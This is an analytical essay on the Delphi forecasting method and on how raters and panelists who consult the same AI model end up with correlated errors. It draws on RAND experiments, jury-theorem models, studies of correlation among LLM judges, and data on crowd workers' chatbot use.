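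Brown explains what became the standard procedure by asking how many people would be alive in the year 2000. The example is simplified from part of a 1964 RAND forecasting study.

In the first round, each panelist estimates the population and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the estimates.

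In the second round, the panelists see these figures, revise their estimates if they want to, and give reasons. Those with low estimates mention birth control, growing prosperity, better education, war and disease, while those with high estimates expect medical advances, better farming and slow acceptance of birth control.

In the third round, the panelists see the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on both sides. They say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why. The discussion became more specific at this stage. Panelists predicted, for instance, that the death rate would drop from 19 per 1,000 people to between 10 and 17.

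In the fourth round, the panelists see the updated figures and a summary of the counter-arguments, and each give a final estimate. The median of these estimates is the panel's answer. Panelists who still disagree don't have to give in.

### What each safeguard is for

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: anonymity, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical group response. Repeating a question and controlling what people hear between rounds solve different problems, so they are better treated as separate safeguards, for a total of four.

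Anonymity is meant to prevent deference to dominant people. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) refers to studies in which the member who talked most had a large influence on the group's opinion, although influential members were no more competent than others. If panelists don't know who gave which answer, they can't give an answer extra weight because of someone's rank or manner. Anonymity also makes it easier for panelists to change their minds. Brown notes that people in ordinary committees are unwilling to abandon an opinion they have expressed in public.

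Repeated rounds let people correct a hasty answer or consider something they had overlooked. The online wiki Sustainability Methods quotes Dalkey and Helmer's complaint that experts who confront one another directly tend to form views too quickly and then either defend those views or be swayed by a persuasive speaker.

Controlled feedback is meant to reduce what Dalkey called noise, the large share of talk in a meeting that serves individual or group interests and does little to solve the problem. Delphi organisers pass on only a summary of the numbers and perhaps an edited list of reasons. This gives them considerable power, since a careless or biased summary reaches every panelist.

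The fourth safeguard, statistical aggregation, reduces the pressure to conform. A committee usually has to agree on something, but the organisers of a Delphi study can calculate a median however much the panelists disagree. Aggregation also ensures that everyone's final answer counts.

Some social pressure remains, because people who see the median know when they are in a minority. In 1967 Dalkey named three possible reasons panelists' answers converge: social pressure, thinking again, and learning from the feedback. RAND's researchers could not yet tell how much each contributed.

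### Whether the rounds make the answer better

In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues at RAND tested the method on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Their panelists were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered alone, saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and answered again.

The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. When the median moved, it improved 64 percent of the time. None of the 11 groups had more medians get worse than improve.

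However, the improvement was small compared with how much the answers converged. For the same amount of spread, the median was further from the truth in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". A panel's answer therefore deserves less trust if its members agree closely after feedback than if they agreed as closely before it.

Dalkey explained part of the improvement by comparing "holdouts", who kept their first answers, with "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts tended to be more accurate from the start, so the swingers' revisions usually moved the group's average towards the truth, as in Becker's decentralized networks.

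However, the holdouts also tended to be close to the median already, so they had little reason to move. How far students moved depended much more on how far their answers were from the median than on how far they were from the truth.

The students may not have needed the feedback. In a RAND test from 1964, 23 people answered 20 questions with feedback between rounds, while 11 others reconsidered their answers without it. Brown reports that the feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but that its second-round medians were no more accurate than the control group's.

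Dalkey's later experiments point weakly the other way. Two groups reconsidered 20 questions without feedback. One group's median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the other's improved on four and got worse on seven. A third group received feedback, and its median improved on eight and got worse on five. Dalkey considered this clear evidence for feedback, but a result of eight against five could easily be luck. When the first two groups received feedback in a third round, one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the other improved on six and got worse on six.

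Adding reasons to the numbers did not help either. In one experiment, Dalkey's team asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half to explain them, and showed their group a summary of the reasons in the next round. A control group saw only the numbers. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate than the control group and improved no more from round to round. In an earlier experiment with reasons but no control group, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. Perhaps the students had few good reasons to share, because they were guessing at facts such as the number of telephones in Africa. Dalkey warned that the students had been shown only more opinions, and that showing them solid facts might work better.

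The comparison with ordinary discussion is more favourable to Delphi. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of 20 questions by questionnaire and the other half in a structured discussion. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion's consensus on seven. That difference could be due to chance, but an outside study by Robert Campbell was more decisive. Business students using Delphi made the more accurate forecasts for 13 of 16 economic indicators, and students using whatever methods they liked did better on two. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups discuss some of their forecasts face to face, most of those forecasts became less accurate.

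### Why the Zurich groups did not improve

These results may seem to conflict with those of Lorenz and colleagues, whose Zurich students converged without a significant gain in accuracy. Delphi panelists who see only an average follow almost the same procedure as the Zurich students who saw their group's average.

The findings are more similar than they look, because in both experiments the answers converged much more than they moved towards the truth. Becker's point that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest gain also applies here. If 64 percent of its 24 combinations of group and question had improved under one kind of feedback, that would have been about 15, and 24 coin tosses give at least 15 heads about 15 percent of the time.

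Part of the remaining difference may come from the number that people saw, which was an inflated average in Zurich and a median at RAND. But showing people the median can't improve the group's answer by itself, because if everyone moved to the median, it would stay where it was. It changes only if some people cross from one side of it to the other, and they need a reason to cross besides wanting to agree.

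In a panel of experts, the other panelists may supply that reason. An economist may not know how much damage a steel mill can withstand, and a specialist in physical vulnerability may not know which industries depend on steel. If they explain their estimates to each other, each can correct an error that the other could not have found alone. The Zurich students exchanged no reasons, and probably knew much the same things about Switzerland. This argument for sharing reasons and varying expertise is plausible, but Dalkey's experiments with students don't test it.

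Recording the first round lets organisers who suspect too much convergence go back to the first answers and use their median and spread instead. Dalkey even suggested that it might be better to skip the second round for questions on which the first answers were already accurate, if organisers could identify them. The recorded first round can't explain why a Delphi panel would become more accurate, though, because the Zurich experimenters recorded one too.

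### The critics and the later evidence

Delphi became popular before anyone had tested it thoroughly. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, and the lack of any consistent way to choose experts. In many cases, experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. If that is generally true, experts may have less special knowledge to exchange than the argument for varied expertise assumes.

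The most serious charge was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Someone who sees the median and moves towards it may have learned something or may only have conformed to the group, and the final answers look the same in both cases. Sackman recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had validated it.

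Sackman says that the results of most Delphi studies are "probably" unreliable, but admits that this is suggested, not proven. He did not show that Delphi panels usually get the answer wrong, and he did not compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods. An organisation that stops using Delphi still needs estimates, and a committee may produce worse ones.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the studies that did make comparisons. Some compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which researchers pool estimates from people who have no contact with each other. Delphi groups did better in 12 of these studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one and tied in two.

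If Delphi were no better than simple pooling, a score of at least 12 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A score of at least 5 to 1 would occur about 11 percent of the time, so the advantage over discussion is less certain. These counts weight large and narrow wins equally, and they depend on which studies researchers chose to publish.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory findings are hard to generalise because the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method. Dalkey's students, for example, answered almanac questions in a few sessions, while the experts on the bomb panel had weeks. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant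 conditions.

The evidence suggests that a Delphi panel's final answer is often somewhat more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates, but that its members agree far more than this gain justifies.

### When the panelists have asked the same AI

All four safeguards concern what passes between panelists, and none restricts what panelists read before the first round. The students in Dalkey's experiments worked in closed sessions with only their own background knowledge, so the results don't show how well Delphi works when everyone has consulted the same source.

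Delphi organisers sometimes supply a common source on purpose. Khodyakov and colleagues say organisers may give panelists a review of the research before or along with the first questionnaire. Brown suggested that a "resource analyst" could look up facts for the whole panel and pass them on with a reference. A mistake in the review or by the analyst can affect the whole panel, but the organisers know what the panelists read and can check it. If panelists privately ask an AI model, the organisers may not know that a common source exists.

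Suppose seven panelists each ask the same AI, which answers 140 when the true value is 100, so it is 40 too high, like the shared source in the earlier example. If their first estimates are scattered evenly around 140, the panelists then see a median of 140. This seems to confirm the AI's answer, and most of them move closer to it. They have followed every rule, but the final median is still 40 too high. The recorded first-round estimates don't help, because they already contain the AI's error.

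The outcome can be worse if some of the panelists did work independently. Suppose that five of the seven used the AI and answered 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150, while the other two worked alone and answered 95 and 105. The median is 135. If the two independent panelists then move halfway towards it, to 115 and 120, the median stays the same but the group's average rises from about 129 to about 134. The feedback has spread the AI's influence to people who never consulted it. Dalkey's experiments suggest that this is a danger, because the students furthest from the median were the most likely to change their answers. Accurate panelists who hold to their answers usually improve a Delphi panel, but in this one they would be under the most pressure to move.

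Anonymity does not reduce the AI's influence and may hide it. In a meeting, someone might mention having asked an AI model, and others might realise that they had all asked the same one. In an anonymous summary, five answers based on that model's advice look like five separate opinions. The AI can then influence the panel without anyone noticing, and its influence may have little to do with its accuracy on the question.

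Statistical aggregation still gives every panelist's answer equal weight, so the AI's error counts once for each panelist who relied on it. A median limits the damage if only a few panelists did, but it offers little protection if most did.

Further rounds are no better if panelists go back to the AI to check their answers. They have plenty of time to do so, since the questionnaires in the 1964 forecasting study were about two months apart. Answers that seem reconsidered may then just repeat the AI's earlier advice.

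A common source would also make it harder for organisers to spot a bad answer. Dalkey found that a group's error tended to be smaller when its first answers were close together and its members rated themselves highly on the question. On the questions where groups rated themselves highest, the median was typically wrong by about 15 percent if the answers were very close together, but by a factor of about 2.6 if they were much more spread out. An AI's answer could make panelists more confident and bring their first estimates together whether or not it was correct. Organisers would then be most inclined to trust the panel on the questions where everyone had copied the same mistake.

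Even if the AI is accurate enough to improve the panel's answer, later rounds will add less than they appear to, because the panelists have less separate information left to exchange.

The exchange of reasons is the safeguard most likely to catch a shared error. A panelist with independent knowledge may recognise that the AI's argument rests on an outdated figure, and say so in the round for criticism. The usual procedure makes this less likely. In the version Dalkey described in 1967, the organisers ask people to justify their estimates only if they are far from the median. When most of the panel has followed the AI, its answer is near the median, so the independent panelists have to explain themselves while the people who relied on it most closely do not. Several of those people may then reply with the same AI-written counter-argument, which the summary could present as a majority view.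 Organisers could instead ask everyone for reasons, but a bad argument will still survive if nobody on the panel knows enough to reject it.

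## One AI advisor shared by a whole rater pool

Raters who never see one another's labels cannot influence each other as people did in the social influence experiments, but they can all ask the same AI model. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists mutual influence and common influence among the causes of dependent votes. Its example of a common influence is an advertising campaign, where many voters' decisions move together because they respond to the same message.

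The AI has the same position as the central person in Becker's star networks, but the comparison is imperfect. Becker's central people could revise their answers after seeing the others' average, whereas an AI model's answer doesn't change when raters disagree with it. Each star network also had its own central person, while a rater pool may use the same AI for a hundred thousand items, so any bias it has will recur.

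Suppose raters score answers out of 100 and each moves 40 percent of the way from their own score to the AI's. If their own scores would have averaged out to the correct score and the AI's score is 20 points too high, the pool's average will be 8 points too high, however many raters there are.

### The argument

The case against letting a whole pool use one advisor has four premises:

1. Pooling labels reduces error only so far as the raters do not share their errors.
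2. Raters who consult the same advisor share its errors.
3. Raters cannot reliably tell the advisor's wrong answers from its right ones.
4. The advisor makes each rater more accurate, but not by enough to make up for the errors they now share.

If all four premises hold, the pool's labels carry less information than its size suggests. Each premise needs some qualification, and a simple model helps show how much.

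### A pool that follows its advisor

Research on Condorcet's theorem has long used a model in which voters follow an "opinion leader". Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces the model to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989). The leader does not vote. Each voter adopts the leader's choice with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is independent of the other voters' own judgments.

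Suppose raters choose between two answers and, working alone, each is right 70 percent of the time. The AI is right 90 percent of the time, and each rater follows it with probability 0.4. A rater's accuracy then rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78.

That average combines two different cases. When the AI is right, a rater can be right by following it or by judging correctly alone, which has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. When the AI is wrong, a rater has to ignore it and judge correctly, which has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. On those items, most raters in a large pool will be wrong, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

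| Raters in the pool | Chance of a correct majority, working alone | Chance of a correct majority, using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.90 |

The AI's advice raises the accuracy of pools with fewer than about 11 raters and lowers the accuracy of larger ones. The advised pool's accuracy peaks at 15 raters, then declines towards 0.90, the AI's own accuracy.

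A very large pool can overrule a wrong AI only if more than half of its members are right when the AI is wrong. If p is a rater's accuracy alone and f is the probability of following the AI, this requires

(1 − f) × p > 1/2, or f < 1 − 1/(2p)

For raters who are right 70 percent of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29. If they follow the AI more often than that, the majority of a very large pool repeats the AI's answer on every item. If they follow it less often, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the pool grows. For example, when raters follow the AI 20 percent of the time (f = 0.2), a majority of 101 is right about 99 percent of the time.

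The threshold is about 0.17 for raters who are right 60 percent of the time and 0.44 for those who are right 90 percent of the time, so less accurate raters reach it at a lower rate of following. It does not depend on the AI's accuracy, although a more accurate AI raises the ceiling on the accuracy of a pool that follows too much. Karge gives an equivalent threshold that also covers choices among more than two options, using the margin by which voters favour the right option over any rival.

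Above the threshold, a large pool is in the same position as Dietrich and List's jurors, who have all heard the same witnesses. Unlike those jurors, raters have some judgment that doesn't come from the shared source, but too little to change the pool's verdict.

The correlation between raters understates how much the shared AI reduces the majority's accuracy. By Karge's formula, the covariance between two raters' votes is f² × a × (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. Here the covariance is 0.0144, which gives a correlation of about 0.08. By the effective-number formula, the 101 raters are then equivalent to about 11 independent ones. But 11 independent raters, each right 78 percent of the time, would produce a correct majority 98 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the actual pool. The estimate is too high because a single correlation averages over all the items, while the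 shared errors are concentrated in the tenth that the AI gets wrong.

### Whether shared errors always make a pool worse

The first premise is that pooling helps only to the extent that errors are not shared. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that, under premises they consider defensible, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", so enlarging a pool would still help even when some errors are shared. In the model above, however, a pool of 101 raters does worse than a pool of 15. Whether size helps depends on how often the shared source leads most raters to the wrong answer.

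Correlation between advisers does not always make their majority vote less accurate. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are all right on 50 percent of questions, all wrong on 20 percent, and split two to one for the right answer on the remaining 30 percent. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their votes have a correlation of about 0.52. The majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the 78.4 percent that independent advisers of the same accuracy would achieve. It does well because no adviser is ever right when the other two are wrong.

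A shared advisor does not produce this convenient pattern. In the model, three raters who use the AI have a correct majority 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for three independent raters with the same individual accuracy of 78 percent. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states only that shared sources and opinion leaders can erode or even reverse the benefit of a larger group, while some kinds of negative correlation can increase it. So the premise is best read as a claim about what a common source usually does.

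### Sharing an advisor without sharing its errors

Two raters who ask the same AI about the same item may get different answers, because they word the question differently or because the model's output is partly random. Sasahara and colleagues point out that repeated answers from one fixed model, under the same prompt and settings, are independent draws with a fixed chance of being right on that item. If that chance were 90 percent on every item, raters with separate chats would pick up unrelated errors. The raters would then be independent, each with an accuracy of 78 percent, and a large pool of them would almost never be wrong.

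But a model could reach the same average by being nearly always right on 90 percent of items and nearly always wrong on the rest. Asking it again about one of the items it gets wrong then gives the same wrong answer. Kohli's tests of nine AI judges suggest that errors depend more on the item than on the wording. The panel's answers held about as much information as 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes, and this hardly changed when the prompt was rephrased, the order of the options was reversed or the output was made more random. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

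Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that influence from a common source does not by itself make votes dependent. In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80 percent of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time and are also right 60 percent of the time. Estlund chose the numbers so that both voters are right in 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6), which makes their votes independent. In a comparison case where the voters ignore the leader, each is right only 55 percent of the time, so in this example deference makes the voters more accurate while their votes remain independent.

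This works only if the voters have some discernment about when to agree with the leader. If they choose at random, independence fails except in special cases, such as a leader who is never wrong. Suppose the leader is right 70 percent of the time and voters agree with the leader 70 percent of the time. Voters who choose at random when to agree will be right 58 percent of the time, but Estlund's condition for independence requires at least 70 percent.

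However, discernment alone is not enough for raters who work separately. In Estlund's example, each voter is right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent of the time when the leader is wrong. This difference links the voters' errors, so something else has to cancel the link. In the example, an odd pattern does this: when the leader is right, one voter's being right lowers the other's chance of being right from 62.5 to 52 percent, and when the leader is wrong, the two voters are always both right or both wrong.

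Estlund offers a second example that is supposed to avoid such oddities, with voters who are independent overall, when the leader is right, and when the leader is wrong. The numbers do not achieve this. When the leader is wrong, one voter's being right still lowers the other's chance, from 50 to 47.5 percent. No other numbers would work either. If only the leader links two equally accurate voters, their covariance is

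a × (1 − a) × (r₁ − r₀)²

where a is the leader's accuracy, and r₁ and r₀ are a voter's accuracy when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. With a leader who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, this is zero only if voters are equally accurate in both cases. (In the model with the AI it is 0.09 × 0.4² = 0.0144, matching Karge's formula.) Estlund admits that the required structure may be implausible in real voting. Raters who have no contact with each other have no obvious way to produce it.

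A pool can correct the AI's errors without full independence, as long as most raters are right when the AI is wrong. This can happen if the raters are especially good at the items the AI often gets wrong. Suppose the AI often misreads jokes in a dialect that the raters speak, and the raters judge such jokes correctly 95 percent of the time when working alone. Even if they follow the AI 40 percent of the time, 57 percent of them will be right when it is wrong, and a large pool will overrule it.

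### Telling wrong advice from right

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether the number of experts on each side should matter. Goldman was concerned with followers who would accept a leader's opinion just as readily if it were false. Such a follower's agreement adds no evidence to the leader's opinion, so a leader with a thousand of these followers still counts as one source.

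In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. The disagreement matters less for rating, because raters are unlikely to adopt an AI's answers completely indiscriminately. If they adopt 60 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, they are twice as likely to adopt an answer when it is right, so each adoption is some evidence for that answer. A developer needs to know how well raters must distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

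Suppose that raters still follow the AI 40 percent of the time overall, but follow only 20 percent of its wrong answers and about 42 percent of its right ones. In the model, the chance that a majority of 101 raters is right then rises from 90.5 to about 99 percent. Raters in a large pool do not have to catch most of the AI's mistakes, as long as they follow less than 29 percent of its wrong answers. They could follow all of its right answers without harming the pool.

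That threshold assumes that raters are as good at the items the AI gets wrong as at any others. If an item is hard for the AI because it is hard for everyone, raters working alone may be right only 55 percent of the time. A large pool would then be right only if raters followed at most 9 percent of the AI's wrong answers. If raters working alone are right less than half the time, a large pool would be wrong even without the AI.

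Some evidence suggests that people and AI models make errors in similar areas. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' forecasts with those of a human forecasting community on questions from five fields, such as technology and health. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the models tended to overestimate the chance of an event in the same fields where people did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But a correlation across only five fields is weak evidence, and on later questions the correlation was −0.28.

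If the inference is right, the raters' errors would already have been correlated before they consulted the AI, so the raters would have less independence to lose, which weakens the argument. But they would also find the AI's mistakes plausible and be less likely to reject them, which strengthens it.

How well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones also depends on whether they can check them. A rater can run a short program or look up a date, but can't easily verify a long medical explanation. The third premise therefore probably holds for some kinds of items and fails for others, and only experiments with people advised by AI can show where it holds.

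### Whether better raters make up for the loss

For a developer who collects only a few labels per item, the fourth premise looks false. With the AI, a single rater's accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, and a five-rater majority's rises from 84 to 90 percent. Anyone who compared the two sets of labels with an answer key would correctly conclude that the AI had improved them.

However, the developer could also ask the AI directly. The AI alone is right 90 percent of the time, while the majority of five advised raters is right 89.6 percent of the time, so the developer would be paying five people for slightly worse labels.

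The same five people would contribute more if they worked alone and the developer counted the AI as a separate voter. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* gives the best rule for independent voters whose accuracy is known, which is to weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The AI's odds are 9 to 1, so its weight is 2.20. Each rater's odds are 7 to 3, so each rater's weight is 0.85. The AI's vote therefore counts as much as about 2.6 raters' votes, and its answer stands unless at least four of the five raters disagree. This procedure is right 92.5 percent of the time.

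Five raters and one AI yield 92.5 percent accuracy if their judgments stay separate until the developer combines them, and 89.6 percent if the raters blend the AI's answers into their own. This comparison assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, and the gain would be smaller if both found the same items hard. But it shows why an improvement in the labels is not enough to refute the premise, since the developer could instead collect the same AI's answers separately and combine them with the raters' answers afterward.

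Raters paid for accuracy have no reason to prefer that alternative. In the model, each rater would do best by following the AI every time. This would raise individual accuracy to 90 percent, but the pool's combined answer would then always be the same as the AI's. As in Farrell's dispute with the Zurich experimenters, what is best for individual answers is not best for someone who wants to combine them.

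### What agreement looks like in such a pool

A developer who does not know that raters used an AI might hope to detect it from their answers. Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking for too little disagreement. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two members are on each side, and calculate how often panels would split this way if their members answered independently. If the observed rate is lower, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, they call the shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence.

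With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, about 95 percent of questions should produce a split. In simulations with correlated advisers, the rate fell to 82.5 percent under moderate correlation (0.2) and 63 percent under strong correlation (0.5). These correlations were between the hidden variables that determined the votes, not between the votes themselves. Unanimous wrong verdicts, which can't be distinguished from unanimous correct ones by the votes alone, became far more common. An independent panel would produce one on about one question in twenty million, the moderately correlated panel on one in 2,000, and the strongly correlated panel on one in 66.

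The same calculation for 14 raters in the follow-the-advisor model gives a smaller deficit. Independent raters who were right 78 percent of the time would split on 85 percent of items, while raters who use the AI split on 77 percent. This gap would be hard to interpret in practice, because a mixture of hard and easy items can create a larger one. Sasahara and colleagues describe independent advisers who are right 51 percent of the time on half the questions and 89 percent on the other half. Their average accuracy is 70 percent, but they split on only 73 percent of questions instead of 95 percent. Some patterns of positive correlation even make splits more common. A dissent deficit is therefore a reason to investigate a pool, but its size does not measure the AI's influence.

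A narrow majority can be more misleading than unanimity. Suppose that 58 of 101 raters choose answer A and 43 choose answer B. If the raters were independent and each right 78 percent of the time, the odds in favour of A would be more than a hundred million to one. In the follow-the-advisor model, however, B has about a 99 percent chance of being right. About 83 of the 101 raters usually agree with the AI when it is right, and just over half do when it is wrong, so a majority of only 58 suggests that the AI wrongly recommended A.

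The raters' votes therefore contain information that a majority vote discards. A developer who knew how often raters followed the AI, and how accurate they were alone, could use the size of the majority to find many of the AI's mistakes. In practice, the developer would rarely know either figure, and a narrow majority could also mean that the item was hard.

Attempts to correct for dependence among AI judges have had mixed results. Kohli tried several established ways of weighting the judges' votes. The stable ones closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports more success with three AI judges. Giving less weight to judges that depended on others was more accurate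 than majority voting or weighting judges by accuracy alone. The two findings are compatible, since a method can beat a majority vote and still recover only a little of the accuracy lost to dependence.

Early agreement among raters is particularly suspect. In the model by Stickler and colleagues, the first observers to decide were up to 20 percent less accurate than later ones. Evidence shared by all the observers often drove the early decisions, while slower observers had usually gathered evidence of their own that pointed the other way. A majority vote among the early deciders helped little. If an AI's answers act as the shared evidence, a developer who stops collecting labels once the first few agree may be collecting mostly the AI's opinion.

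### Whether several AIs would help

A developer could avoid relying on one shared advisor by having different raters use different AIs. Suppose half of a very large pool uses one AI and half uses another. Each AI is right 90 percent of the time, and raters follow its advice with probability 0.4. When only one AI is wrong, 62 percent of the raters are still right, so the majority fails only when both AIs are wrong. If the AIs' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of items, and the pool's accuracy would be 99 percent, up from 90 percent with one shared AI.

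The gain shrinks as the AIs' errors become more correlated. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on one dataset. At that level, both AIs would be wrong on 4.5 percent of items, so the pool would be right on 95.5 percent. At a correlation of 0.77, the pool would be right on 92 percent.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that correlation, the effective-number formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters; Spiro's figure is 1.3.

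This almost certainly overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome recorded as 0 or 1. Two forecasters of the same question share its outcome, which makes their errors similar even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, two people who know nothing about the questions might scatter their forecasts at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

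*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Nearly every pair agreed more often than random picking would predict. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably also choose the same ones.

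Choosing AIs from different companies does not guarantee that their mistakes will differ. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek.

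These are older models, and the correlations among today's models may be different. If better models continue to make more similar mistakes, a second AI will add less as models improve. But better models also make fewer mistakes for raters to share, so the pool could become more accurate even as its advisors become more alike.

Similar mistakes across models also cause problems when the items being rated are written by AI. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. They found that this overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model made the same mistake. Scores were especially inflated for models from the same company. Raters who ask an AI to help them judge another AI's answers may therefore get bad advice on the mistakes that the two models share. Having half the raters consult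 a different AI would not solve this if that model makes the same mistakes.

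## How far raters are exposed to AI, and what it does to their judgments

AI can influence raters' judgments in three ways. Developers may build AI suggestions into the rating tool, showing a proposed label next to each item. Raters may consult a chatbot on their own initiative. Or they may rate without AI but bring views they formed while using it in everyday life. Developers know when they show suggestions and can sometimes detect chatbot use, but they can hardly tell where a rater's opinions came from.

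### How many raters use AI

Some projects show raters an AI's suggested labels because this saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an AI's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they worked without seeing the AI's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50 percent longer, so the labels stayed visible for the next 160 texts. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the AI's labels only after they had recorded their own, to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

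The newest figures on unrequested chatbot use come from summer 2025, and from surveys rather than rating work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 percent).

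With so few participants, the true rate for Prolific could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, but chance cannot explain the gap between the sites. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, since 41 percent of participants on that site had closely related internet addresses. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* separately analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9 percent gave answers consistent with AI use or other outside help, despite measures to deter it.

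Neither method would work well on typical rating tasks, because a rater who clicks on answer A or B has nothing to paste. Raters could also use AI at a different rate on these tasks. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67 percent of the suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91 percent of the others, even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Many people apparently had AI write their text but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves.

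The best-known estimate comes from *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production* (2023), which estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise scientific abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used the same kind of task with 168 people on Prolific because it is laborious for people and easy for AI. AI use on such a task is a poor guide to AI use on a task that takes a single click.

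Programs that complete whole surveys on their own seem to have been rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of them on most platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, at 16 percent, and those were probably older scripted bots. All these figures will soon be out of date as AI agents improve. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) is intended to measure AI use among about 3,000 Prolific participants, on tasks that include data labeling.

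Everyday exposure to AI is much more common. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, a 2026 Pew survey found that 49 percent of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024.

One of Xu and Malkin's questions shows how separate people can end up with similar answers. They asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those 16 chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

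### Suggestions built into the rating tool

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect a pool's labels. The 410 annotators they hired through Prolific made more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, annotators ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme became a label if at least three of them chose it.

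A control group saw no suggestions. The other annotators saw the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had proposed, presented in one of three ways: as a plain list of "Suggested tags" below the excerpt, as the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighted in the answer form.

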